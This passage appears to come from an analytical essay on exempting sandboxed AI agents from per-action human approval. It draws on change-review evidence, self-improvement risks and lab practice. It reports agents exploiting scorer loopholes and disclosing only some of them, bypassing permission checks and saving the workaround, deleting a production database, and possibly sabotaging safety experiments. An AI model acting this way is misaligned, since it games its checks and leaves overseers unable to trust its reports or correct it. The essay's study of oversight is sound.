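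Kaptein and colleagues object to human approval as a general solution for three reasons. A large group of agents generates more requests than people can review, a violation may happen before anyone sees a request, and an attacker can lead an agent to the request through steps that each look harmless. They still think approval is useful, because a person who sees the whole history can use judgment that no fixed rule captures. But something else has to decide when to ask for approval and what to show the reviewer.

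They propose a policy engine, a program outside the agent that checks each action before it happens. Every policy gives the action a score *π* from 0 to 1, meant as the probability that it would break that policy, given the agent's identity, its actions so far and what other agents have done. For example, one policy scores any outgoing message by the most sensitive data the agent has read. If that data rates 4 on a scale of 5, the message scores 0.8, but the same message from an agent that has read nothing sensitive scores 0. The engine then combines the scores:

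*v* = 1 − (1 − *π*₁)(1 − *π*₂)…

With scores of 0.8 and 0.5, *v* = 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The engine allows the action, pauses the agent so a person can look, or ends the task, depending on thresholds the organisation sets.

The paper presents a design but no experiments, and all three authors have ties to Kyvvu, which is developing such an engine. The scores in Kyvvu's version are severity ratings that nobody has yet checked against real violations. Kaptein and colleagues also assume that agents don't plan ways around the engine, and they admit that an agent able to write code could bypass it. They would therefore limit or sandbox code execution for high-risk uses, so their approach still needs a boundary.

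Their argument supports premise 2 by giving another reason why approving single actions prevents little harm, but it also counts against premise 4. If the maintenance agent tries 60 versions of its prompt line on the same test conversations and submits the winner with its score, an employee who sees only the new line and the score will find nothing wrong with either. Only a record of the whole search would reveal that the agent picked the luckiest of 60.

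### The cost of asking

Waiting for a person to approve a change can take longer than the review itself. If the agent tests those 60 versions and waits ten minutes for permission each time, the search takes ten hours longer. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25 per cent more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. The true gain may be smaller, because those customers chose to adopt it and more changes are not necessarily better ones.

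*Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try* (Witts, 2026) reports that security leaders have also complained that people become a bottleneck. But the executive it quotes, Francis deSousa of Google Cloud, was talking about defence against automated attacks, where a breach can take thirty seconds. Prompt edits are rarely that urgent and can usually wait until morning.

The more important claim in premise 3 is that sandbox approvals use up attention that people need elsewhere. *Streamlining change approval*, guidance from the software delivery research programme DORA, lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake, because reviewers then can't concentrate on the risky ones.

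Reviewers who see fewer sandbox prompts won't necessarily review releases more carefully. If a developer answers the sandbox prompts and a manager approves releases, removing the prompts doesn't help the manager. Even when one person does both jobs, the effect depends on why that person stopped reading prompts carefully. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two possible reasons doctors ignore computer warnings: they may have too much to process, or they may have grown used to seeing the same warning repeatedly. Fewer sandbox prompts should quickly help an overloaded reviewer, but a reviewer who has learned to click through may well keep doing so at release, particularly if the release request looks like every other prompt.

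### The same people approve releases

Premise 4 is attractive because a release is a single decision about a finished edit, made before any passenger encounters it. But the evidence behind premise 2 seems to count against it. If people approve nearly every action an agent proposes, they may approve its proposed releases just as readily.

Experience with ordinary software suggests that human approval often doesn't stop bad changes. *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a review by the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, examined over a million production changes that financial firms made in 2019. Change advisory boards approved more than 90 per cent of major changes, and some boards rejected nothing all year. Major changes generally get the most scrutiny, yet 3.8 per cent of them caused an incident, compared with 1.6 per cent of all changes. The DORA research programme on software delivery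 found no evidence that more formal, external review was associated with a lower failure rate.

The boards may have been useful despite these figures. Teams may repair or withdraw a weak proposal because they know a board will see it, and major changes are more complex to begin with. But the FCA questioned whether boards provided much assurance, and suggested that many coordinate changes without really checking them.

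Even if the reviewer catches very few errors, a human release decision keeps duties separate, identifies someone who answers for the change and creates a pause in which the tests can run. But a defender of human approval can't rely on these benefits alone. If the reviewer catches nothing, only the tests and the ability to restore the old version protect passengers, and a system that released its own changes could have both.

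### Whether fewer, fuller decisions get better review

Supporters of the exception usually reply that release decisions will be better because there will be fewer of them and each will come with more information. These two reasons need to be tested separately.

Hospitals have tried reducing the number. Their ordering software warns doctors when two drugs may interact badly, and doctors dismiss most of the warnings. In January 2014 a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore switched off every interaction alert of intermediate severity and kept only the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before and after, counting an alert as accepted if the doctor erased the order. These are the results for orders that triggered exactly one alert:

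| Type of alert | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 2.1% of 19,217 | 3.9% of 4,461 |
| Duplicate order | 7.7% of 18,544 | 7.7% of 23,290 |
| Drug allergy | 21.4% of 2,274 | 17.9% of 2,199 |

The acceptance rate for interaction alerts nearly doubled but remained tiny. The rise may have nothing to do with attention, because the remaining alerts were more serious and doctors may always have accepted those more often. The other two rows are a better test because the hospital did not change those alerts. It had hoped doctors would pay more attention to them, but they did not.

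*Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* similarly reports that removing about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month did not significantly change what doctors prescribed. Doctors at another large hospital overrode even "very severe" alerts in 88.2 per cent of 38,409 cases, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. They may usually have been right, because pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended something different in only 3.2 per cent of cases.

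Choosing the alerts well seems to matter more than cutting their number. When nine Dutch intensive care units used alerts only for drug combinations that are dangerous in intensive care, the rate of high-risk combinations fell by 12 per cent. Four of the units had not previously used interaction alerts, so having fewer alerts can't explain the whole improvement.

The evidence for fuller decisions is more encouraging but less direct, because none of it comes from people deciding on a release. Claude Code's users push back on plans far more often than on single actions, and Yan's participants did fairly well with prompts in plain language.

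A reviewer needs more information about each change, and bundling more changes into each decision makes the review harder. If an agent works alone for a week and then submits forty edits together, the reviewer has only one decision to make, but it is a very hard one. DORA found that heavy approval processes lead to larger, less frequent releases and higher failure rates, and firms in the FCA's review did better with small, frequent releases. The exception could easily lead the airline to large batches if the agent produces edits faster than anyone can read them.

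The evidence supports the modest claim that people engage more with a clear proposal than with a stream of commands. It does not show that dropping sandbox prompts would by itself improve release decisions, so the airline would have to improve those decisions directly.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose the maintenance agent would ask for approval of 10,000 sandbox actions a year. A hundred of these would each cause damage to the sandbox that costs £200 to repair, and the employee who answers the prompts blocks 15 of them. Each prompt takes 30 seconds, and the employee's time costs £60 an hour. The same employee reviews 200 releases a year, of which ten are bad and would cost £20,000 each if missed. The employee catches five of the ten while also answering sandbox prompts. Suppose the employee would catch six without the prompts.

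| Effect of removing the prompts | Change in yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Fifteen more harmful actions in the sandbox | + £3,000 |
| 83 hours of staff time saved | − £5,000 |
| One more bad release caught | − £20,000 |
| Total | − £22,000 |

The prompts are not worth keeping if the boundary is perfect. If it may not be, let *p* be the yearly chance that the agent gets through an unknown hole and does £2 million of damage unless someone blocks it. If the employee would have blocked it 15 per cent of the time, removing the prompts adds an expected cost of 0.15 × *p* × £2 million, or £300,000 × *p*. At *p* = 1 per cent this is £3,000, and the airline still gains £19,000. The gain disappears when *p* reaches about 7.3 per cent.

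That margin is comfortable, but it depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Yearly gain with a perfect boundary | Chance of a breach that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| As above | £22,000 | 7.3% |
| Release review does not improve | £2,000 | 0.67% |
| A breach costs £50 million | £22,000 | 0.29% |
| Both of these | £2,000 | 0.027% |

Removing the prompts is a mistake at a yearly breach risk of 1 in 150 if release review does not improve, and the hospital evidence suggests it might not. For a laboratory that could lose £50 million, a risk of only about 1 in 3,750 is enough. The average loss may also understate the problem for an organisation that couldn't survive a breach.

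The calculation so far holds *p* constant, but an agent that doesn't have to wait will do more. Suppose *p* doubles from 1 to 2 per cent. The expected cost of a breach then rises from £17,000 (after the 15 per cent that the employee would have blocked) to £40,000. The extra £23,000 is slightly more than the whole gain. This comparison leaves out the value of the extra work, which could be enough to restore a net gain.

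Approval might also stop more breaches than the 15 per cent suggests. If breaking out takes ten separate commands and the employee has an independent 15 per cent chance of stopping each, the chance of stopping at least one is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 per cent. The gain would then disappear at a breach risk of 1.4 per cent. But the chances are probably far from independent, because someone who misunderstands the first command is likely to misunderstand the next nine.

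The result changes most if an automated reviewer replaces the employee. If the reviewer blocked 80 per cent of breaches, the expected harm from breaches would fall, unless the agent's extra activity made an attempted breach more than about four times as likely. So the organisation may do best to replace the human approval prompts in the sandbox with automated review.

### Limits on how long an agent works alone

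If extra activity makes a breach more likely, one response is to limit the activity. Osogami (2025), a researcher at IBM, argues in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* that regulators should set rules for advanced agents according to how autonomously they operate. Existing rules are often based on how much computation went into training a model. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Osogami objects that agents now get much of their ability from computation they do while working, which is harder to measure. An agent can, however, count its own actions, even though no one can observe the full state of the world it acts in.

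In the simplest version of the proposal, an agent may take *T* actions in a row only after developers have good evidence that every sequence of *T* − 1 actions carries very low risk. After *T* actions, it must check with a person. Developers would submit a list of the actions the agent may take, the proposed limit and evidence that shorter sequences are safe, and a regulator would decide. When several agents work together, their actions count toward a single limit, so a company can't avoid it by dividing the work.

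This seems to conflict with the exception, under which an agent might take thousands of unapproved actions, but Osogami would let the rule count only actions with a tangible effect on the world, such as calls to outside services. In a well-bounded sandbox, that count would stay close to zero until release. If the boundary failed, the limit could be a useful second defence, as long as something outside the agent kept the count.

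The length of a sequence is a crude measure of danger, though. The agent at PocketOS deleted a production database in nine seconds, while a maintenance agent can run ten thousand simulated conversations without hurting anyone. Shorter sequences also provide little evidence about an agent that behaves well until a certain date or until nobody is watching, a possibility that Osogami acknowledges. How well the limit works also depends on the person the agent asks for approval. If that person approves almost everything, an agent with a limit of 100 actions can take 10,000 by asking a hundred times. Osogami's main concern is human extinction, and the proposal is a baseline for further research, so it would be unfair to expect a finished rule for test systems.

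### How exceptions spread

Critics of any exception can object that it will expand over time. The history of auto mode partly supports them. Anthropic released it on 24 March 2026, according to *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code* (2026). By mid-August it was the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, and in October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps. Users were also widening their own exceptions. In June the share of active command-line users who had written a standing rule to allow shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

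Financial firms have long had an exception for emergency changes, which go through faster and with fewer checks. These made up 3 to 5 per cent of changes overall in the FCA's review, but almost 20 per cent at some firms. The FCA's explanation is that firms with older technology had more real emergencies, though the higher share could also mean that staff were calling ordinary changes emergencies to avoid the board. Emergency changes caused new incidents 1.5 per cent of the time, slightly less often than other changes, although firms may have recorded some failures under the incident that was already open.

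An exception can spread without doing obvious harm, and sometimes it spreads because the evidence is good. Anthropic published its tests in the same announcement that made auto mode the default. A strict rule can also fail, because people who find approval tiresome switch it off altogether, as many Claude Code users had done. Auto mode reversed some of that, since while it is on, it suspends any standing rule broad enough to let an agent run arbitrary code.

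A boundary made of technical limits should also be harder to stretch than a word like "emergency", because an engineer can check whether a password works on the live system. The main pressure to extend the exception will come later, when months of trouble-free work in the sandbox make it seem natural to let small edits go live without approval. The four premises don't support that step. Premises 1 and 4 are both false in production, where an agent's actions can directly harm passengers and a change that releases itself goes live without a separate decision. Extending the exception to live systems would need a different argument, such as Wang and Qi's, which relies on changes being easy to undo and on a verifier whose performance has been measured.

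### Who answers for what the agent did

Another general objection is that nobody will be responsible for actions that nobody approved. Philosophers have discussed this problem mainly in relation to autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments have called for "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it means. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) defines the term by two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

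Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on, so that it would behave differently if they were different. One example of failure is an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. The airline's agent would fail in the same way if it raised the share of confirmed cancellations by making cancellation so tedious that most passengers gave up. It would be responding to the score and not to the reason the airline cared about confirmation.

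Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person need not act at the last moment. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the time of a crash, but is still responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the view of some critics of autonomous weapons that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. They add that a person's presence is not enough if, for example, the person only pushes a button by reflex when a light goes on.

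On this account, the exception need not make responsibility untraceable. An engineer who understands the agent, sets up its sandbox and accepts responsibility for what happens there can satisfy the tracing condition without approving individual actions. A tester who clicks "allow" on a command they haven't read does not satisfy it. The account also supports changing the environment when the machine itself can't be trusted. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists might remain under human control if it has a separate lane, and a sandbox applies much the same idea.

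But tracing can fail even when everybody is well-meaning and competent. In their example, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Each has only half of what the condition requires, so nobody satisfies it. Something similar could easily happen at the airline if the contractor who built the test system knows that it can reach the internet, but the manager who let the agent run on its own believes that it can't. Asking the manager to approve each command would not help, because the manager would be approving them under the same mistaken belief.

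The condition is just as demanding at release, so premise 4 requires more than a signature. An employee who approves an edit without understanding its likely effects is formally accountable but doesn't give the airline meaningful control over it. How much understanding is enough remains unclear. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept a person who is "in the position to understand" the system's possible effects, but a company could stretch that phrase to cover almost anyone when an agent takes thousands of steps.

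Their discussion of pilots gives a more practical test. Before relying on an aircraft's automatic systems, a pilot has to check, or have someone else check, that the systems will let the pilot do what duty requires. The designers have to make that check possible. A manager who lets an agent work unapproved has a similar duty to check the sandbox first. If the contractor's design makes that check impossible, the contractor shares responsibility for a breach.

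## When the agent is changing an AI system, or itself

Checking a sandbox before work starts makes sense if the agent will be much the same when it finishes. That is a safe assumption when the agent is repairing a booking form, but less safe when its job is to improve an AI system, particularly itself. The airline's maintenance agent is a mild case, since it only rewrites a few lines of another agent's prompt. The hard cases are at AI laboratories, where agents write training code, run experiments and produce data for the next model.

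### Why these changes are harder to contain

Engineers can only test a sandbox with the agents they already have. If one of those agents trains a better model and then runs it to test its performance, the new model will be in a sandbox that nobody has tested against anything so capable. The UK's AI Security Institute made a similar mistake over a longer period when it kept allowing internet access that it had judged acceptable for earlier models. The sandbox therefore has to contain any model the agent produces, as well as the agent itself.

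The agent can also influence its test results, even if it can't edit the tests. It may choose which experiments to report, or write training data that happens to resemble the test questions. Ordinary programs can also fit their tests too closely, but a laboratory may use a flawed AI model to grade the next model or write that model's training data. Restoring the flawed model's old weights would then not fix the models that had already learned from it.

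*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two coding agents that each find a way around a permission check. One agent uses the workaround once and keeps no record of it. The other gets a high score for finishing the task, saves the workaround as a skill and uses it again. A model later trained on records of this work may pick up the same habit, and deleting the skill would not remove the habit from the model.

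Gong and colleagues describe self-improving systems by how long a change lasts, how much of itself the system may alter, and how much of the cycle of proposing, testing and adopting changes runs without outside help. The sandbox exception directly increases only the last, and an organisation can compensate by limiting the other two. The airline could let the maintenance agent edit only the customer-service prompt, and wipe the agent's memory after each session. A laboratory is less able to set such limits, because it wants improvements that last and that alter much of the system.

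Selection can make a system more dangerous even when the agent's proposals are no worse than before. In an example from the same paper, an agent proposes two changes, one that leads to harmful actions 10 per cent of the time and another that does so 30 per cent of the time, an average of 20 per cent. If the verifier always selects the second, perhaps because it finishes more tasks, selection alone adds 10 percentage points of risk. An organisation can detect this only if it keeps the rejected proposals and measures their risks too.

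Changes that are safe separately may also be unsafe together. Suppose one edit lets the airline's agent remember earlier conversations, and another lets it issue small vouchers without asking. Each could pass its tests, but together they might let a passenger who once talked the agent into a voucher get another on every call. Gong and colleagues list the safety of combined updates as an open problem, and nobody has a general method for showing that a long series of approved changes is safe because each change was safe on its own.

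Gong and colleagues' paper is a survey and a framework, with no new experiments. Much of the evidence it cites concerns separate parts of the process, such as hidden behaviours that survive later safety training, or traits that pass from one model to another through generated data. They acknowledge that some of these studies don't necessarily show that risk builds up over repeated rounds of self-improvement. It is plausible that risk builds up this way, but we don't know by how much.

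### The 2024 red line

The strictest prominent position on self-improvement comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists from China and the West. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which participants signed in Beijing in March 2024, requires "explicit human approval and assistance" for any AI system to "be able to copy or improve itself". The red line also covers creating new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities", and developers must show that their systems will not cross it. The 24 signatories included Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

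Taken literally, this rule allows no sandbox exception. It doesn't mention environments, so an agent that improves itself on a sealed test machine breaks it just as it would in production. The words "be able to" make the rule stricter, because a laboratory would break it by giving an agent the means to improve itself, even if the agent never used them. The rule also requires human assistance as well as approval, and a manager who authorises a month of unattended work has arguably approved the work but hasn't assisted with it.

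A defender of the exception could reply that people do approve and assist when they choose the goal, build the sandbox, start the run and decide what leaves the sandbox. That is a reasonable reading of "approval", though an "explicit" approval would then have to cover thousands of changes nobody had thought of when the run began. The statement doesn't define how specific an approval must be.

It also sets no minimum size for an improvement. If the airline's maintenance agent added a note to its own instructions about reading booking records, that would count as improving itself without approval. The signatories were worried about catastrophes and surely did not have this in mind. But if readers are expected to leave out trivial cases, someone has to say which cases are trivial.

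The more recent *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026), from a different initiative, is easier to reconcile with the exception. It opposes fully automated recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same, unless people can monitor the process and halt it if necessary. A laboratory could meet that condition with a well-monitored sandbox that it can reliably switch off, but a sandbox alone would not be enough.

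IDAIS has recently concentrated on other dangers. Its London meeting in 2026 called for action against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, and mentioned loss of control as one of the challenges ahead, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The signatories haven't necessarily abandoned their 2024 position, but the meeting did not further define "approval".

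### Four safeguards in place of a definition

A year after the Beijing statement, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) noted that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear". The paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, which the Safe AI Forum, the organiser of IDAIS, convened to identify the risks and ways to reduce them. It proposes two thresholds and four things developers should do before reaching them, but it doesn't supply the missing criteria.

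A laboratory reaches the first threshold when agents automate most of its internal research and engineering. The test is whether the laboratory would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers.

Agents cross the second threshold if they can quickly, for example within a year, make themselves or other AI systems catastrophically dangerous, meaning able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They must also be able to do this with less than 100 times the computation that leading developers use for training, and with no more help than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills could give. Clymer and colleagues say that AI may never cross this threshold.

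| Before this point | Developers should | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Agents automate most research and engineering | Thoroughly understand how their systems are trained, tested and shown to be safe | Agents sabotaging safety work |
| Agents automate most research and engineering | Be able to detect agents seriously misusing computing power | Agents running unauthorised training or research |
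| Agents can rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities | Quickly tell their home government about catastrophic risks that emerge | Governments learning of a danger too late |
| Agents can rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities | Secure critical software against theft by people or AI systems | Dangerous systems spreading and continuing to improve |

None of these safeguards requires a person to approve each change, so they are compatible with a sandbox exception. A sandbox with a fixed computing quota would also help with the second, because the agent couldn't reach the machines it would need to secretly train a large model.

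The first safeguard is harder to satisfy. Clymer and colleagues warn that an agent with goals of its own might falsify the results of a safety experiment, put bugs in code or plant something dangerous in training data. A sandbox doesn't stop this kind of sabotage, because the false result leaves through a permitted channel and a researcher then relies on it. The proposed remedies are to monitor training data and experimental code, and to have people who understand the details. Developers should not let AI systems judge safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. Under the exception, people in a laboratory would therefore not have to approve the agent's steps, but they would still have to understand its work.

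The thresholds are "communication tools, not triggers for action", and nobody has to follow them. But the paper is useful for deciding what approval should achieve. If the aim is to stop sabotage, having a person click to approve each command is a poor method, and having a researcher who can explain how the model was trained is probably a better one.

### An approver the agent cannot change

By 2026, researchers were proposing more specific ways to let agents improve AI systems with limited supervision. Gong and colleagues recommend that an organisation limit what the agent may modify, test each proposed change separately from the working system, have someone independent verify and authorise it, and record where each change came from and what later depended on it. For example, a coding agent could propose new skills but not alter its security tests or expand its own permissions.

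The strictest requirement applies when the proposed change affects the tests or the procedure for adopting changes. Approval must stay with "an authority that the proposed update cannot itself modify or replace". Without that rule, an agent could propose a small change that weakens the approval procedure, then use the weaker procedure to get other changes approved. The authority need not be a person, though a second model may share the agent's blind spots.

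The sandbox reading fits this scheme well. Gong and colleagues suggest testing changes on sandboxed copies, and they treat the results only as evidence for a decision. The exception would cover the agent's work on its copy, but not adopting the result or changing the people or programs that decide on adoption.

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a working system with a similar division. The Infinity Machine is a research agent that one person built and ran with a laptop and a cloud account. Its editable part, the "genome", contains prompts, tools, skills and a playbook of lessons from earlier work. The agent can't write to a separate "kernel", which contains the scoring programs, hidden test data, budgets and rules for accepting changes. At the airline, the equivalent would be to let the maintenance agent rewrite its own instructions while keeping the simulated passengers and the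 pass mark on a machine it can't alter.

When an agent proposes an edit to the genome, the kernel checks these conditions:

- The edit changes at most 12 files and leaves every kernel file identical.
- The edited agent's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, does not fall by more than 0.03 on either a familiar set of tasks or a held-out set.
- The edited agent costs no more than 1.5 times as much to run as the current one.

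An edit that meets these conditions takes effect without human approval, unless it raises the score by more than 0.3. The kernel holds edits with larger gains for a person to review, which is sensible because a sudden large gain often comes from a faulty test. Reviewers therefore spend time only on edits whose results look odd.

However, the kernel compares each edit only with the current version, so small changes can add up past these limits. Four edits that each gain 0.1 would raise the score by 0.4 without anybody reviewing them, and five that each make the agent 1.5 times as expensive would together make it about 7.6 times as expensive. A fixed reference version like Lonkar's would catch the cumulative change.

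Ganesan's experiments don't show how well the gate works over a long series of changes, because only one self-written change reached it. In that change, the system summarised the lessons of 16 earlier runs in its playbook. The new version scored 0.944 on the familiar tasks, up from 0.927, and both versions scored 1.000 on the held-out tasks. But the new version cost 2.02 times as much, so the kernel rejected it. Every discovery Ganesan reports, including four improvements on published results in quantum information, therefore came from the original genome. Ganesan concludes that there is no evidence yet that the machine improves itself on these problems.

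In the experiments, the agents could not alter the scoring programs, but they exploited weaknesses in them four times, usually on the first attempt. One task was to build the smallest model that could add ten-digit numbers, scored by its number of adjustable parameters. An agent got the count down to one in two and a half minutes by writing four parameters into the code as constants, which the scorer did not count. In another task, a search for planets in telescope data, an agent noticed that the scorer did not limit credit for events seen only once or twice, and submitted 279 of them.

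In both cases the agent had described the loophole in its own report before Ganesan noticed it in the scores. One did so in its notebook, and the other when asked what a reviewer might object to. Ganesan recommends reading the notebooks as an easy way to detect cheating, and an employee deciding on a release could do the same. But agents disclosed only two of the four exploits, and an agent that wanted to hide one would presumably leave it out. Of 39 runs that appeared to beat the solution they started from, 8 owed some or all of their gain to a scorer that Ganesan later fixed.

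Protecting the tests from edits therefore solves only part of the problem. Ganesan found that hiding test data and trying to break the scoring program before relying on it were more useful than giving the agents better instructions.

The Infinity Machine can also write its own tests. In three fully autonomous runs, one agent chose a problem and wrote the scoring program, a second tried to fool that program, and a third checked the final answer without seeing the program. These checks caught one outdated record before any search began. But in one run worse answers scored higher, and none of the checks detected this because they tested only whether the program accepted valid answers and rejected invalid ones, not whether it ranked the valid ones correctly. A person who looked at two examples might well have spotted the error.

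All of this comes from one operator using one model for most of the work, with no repeated trials. Ganesan saw no attempts to escape a sandbox or read hidden data, but did not search the records systematically for them.

### What laboratories already do

Automated AI development is already routine at the companies that build the most advanced models. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. Before Claude Code's preview launch in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

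Anthropic may already have crossed the first threshold in *Bare Minimum Mitigations*. In March 2026 it asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would without any AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. If that were right, taking away the agents would cut output by three-quarters, while laying off half the staff would cut it by roughly half. The two losses would be equal if agents only doubled output. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower than fourfold, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, so it is uncertain whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. But a laboratory in this position should already have the first two safeguards.

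People at Anthropic still direct the agents and review their code, but they can't keep up with the volume. An automated reviewer now reads each proposed change before it is merged. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is a useful addition, but it would still have missed most of them. The bottleneck is review before release, so an exception for sandbox work would not relieve it and could make it worse by producing more code to review.

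One Anthropic experiment comes close to the sandbox reading. Researchers gave a group of agents an open safety problem, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and let them design and run every experiment. The score measured how far they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's full ability. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing.

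Approving each experiment would probably have added little. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents did much better than the researchers within those limits. But the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. A laboratory that had adopted the method because of its score would have gotten worse results than it expected, which is a good reason to keep a separate decision at release.

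Human judgment still matters in choosing what to do next. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour, and a model judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggested next step to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Someone who steers the work now and then may therefore contribute more than someone who approves every command.

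Researchers disagree about how strict the rules should be. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from laboratories, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees were split on whether red lines were a good idea, but almost all favoured some form of transparency, such as requiring laboratories to report how far they have automated their research.

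Even supporters of red lines saw problems with them. An abstract line such as "no autonomous self-improvement" is hard to measure, but a precise one, such as a benchmark score, may have little to do with the danger. One former laboratory researcher called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Much the same could be said of a sandbox's limits. A network block applies whether or not an experiment is dangerous, but an engineer can check that it is in place. Such limits are easier to specify than self-improvement because they concern what an agent can reach, not how clever its work is.

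The interviews also suggest that a laboratory could stretch the exception by keeping a model internal and calling it non-production. Of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. A model that runs experiments on the main cluster or writes code for the next model controls real resources, so it is in production even if no customer can use it. Giving it that work should therefore count as a release and need a person's approval. Otherwise a laboratory could use a model to build its successors without anyone having approved its release.

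Field and colleagues invited 182 people, whom they did not choose at random, and those who agreed to take part may have been unusually interested in the subject. The interviews also took place before most of the changes Anthropic describes, so opinions may have shifted since.

### Waiting before the next model

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the signatories included chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Fortune (2026) described the letter's language as careful and slightly vague. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the letter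 requested the means to slow down later, not a slowdown now.

The letter concerns the speed of the whole field, not who approves which change, so it is compatible with a sandbox exception. But such an exception would probably speed up AI development, because agents could work without waiting for people. Someone could reasonably think the exception safe for one company and still worry about the effects of every laboratory adopting it.

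Anthropic's chief executive has since proposed a specific delay. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November, he set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including a wait before a much stronger model may help to build the next one. The legal wait would be 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

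The length of the wait matters because it limits how many times a year one model can help build a better one. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow about four rounds a year, a 60-day wait about six, and a 14-day wait 26. Training a large model currently takes far longer than two weeks, so Anthropic's own rule probably does little to limit the number of rounds. Its main benefit is that it gives people two weeks to study a new model before relying on it.

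This kind of wait can work alongside the sandbox exception because it restricts which model may do the work, not each change the model makes. An older model that had finished its wait could keep running sandbox experiments without approval. The new model could not do so yet, giving engineers time to test whether the boundary holds against it.

To find out how good a new model is at AI research, though, a laboratory has to let it do some. If the rule banned that during the wait, even in a sandbox, people would learn less from the delay. A better rule would allow such research as a test but forbid anyone from using the results to build the next model until the wait was over.

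"Much stronger" would also need a fixed baseline, such as the last model that went through a full wait. Otherwise a series of modest improvements might never trigger the rule.

Karpf (2026) raised a more basic objection to the September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioning whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The November plan partly answers this by calling for legal rules. Until those rules exist, the company that would gain from using a new model early also decides how long to wait and whether the model is safe enough to use.

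## Approval given in advance in existing rules

In several fields, somebody approves a type of change and its conditions once, and later changes of that type, called pre-authorised changes, go ahead without a new decision. If an airline manager could approve a month of sandbox work this way, the maintenance agent would arguably need no exception, because a person would already have approved everything it did. That argument depends on how much the approver knows about the coming changes, and most existing schemes require approvers to know more than anyone knows about what an agent searching for improvements will do.

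| Scheme | What somebody approves in advance | Who approves | What falls outside the approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard change in an IT department | A routine procedure | The organisation's own change manager or board | Any departure from the procedure |
| US change plan for medical devices with AI | A list of modifications and the tests for them | The regulator | A modification that is not on the list or fails its tests |
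| Foreseen changes under the EU AI Act | Changes described in the system's first assessment | Often the company that makes the system | An unforeseen change that affects compliance or the system's purpose |
| Attested action, a 2026 proposal | The conditions for taking an action | The organisation that writes the policy | An action whose evidence is missing or out of date |

### Routine changes in IT departments

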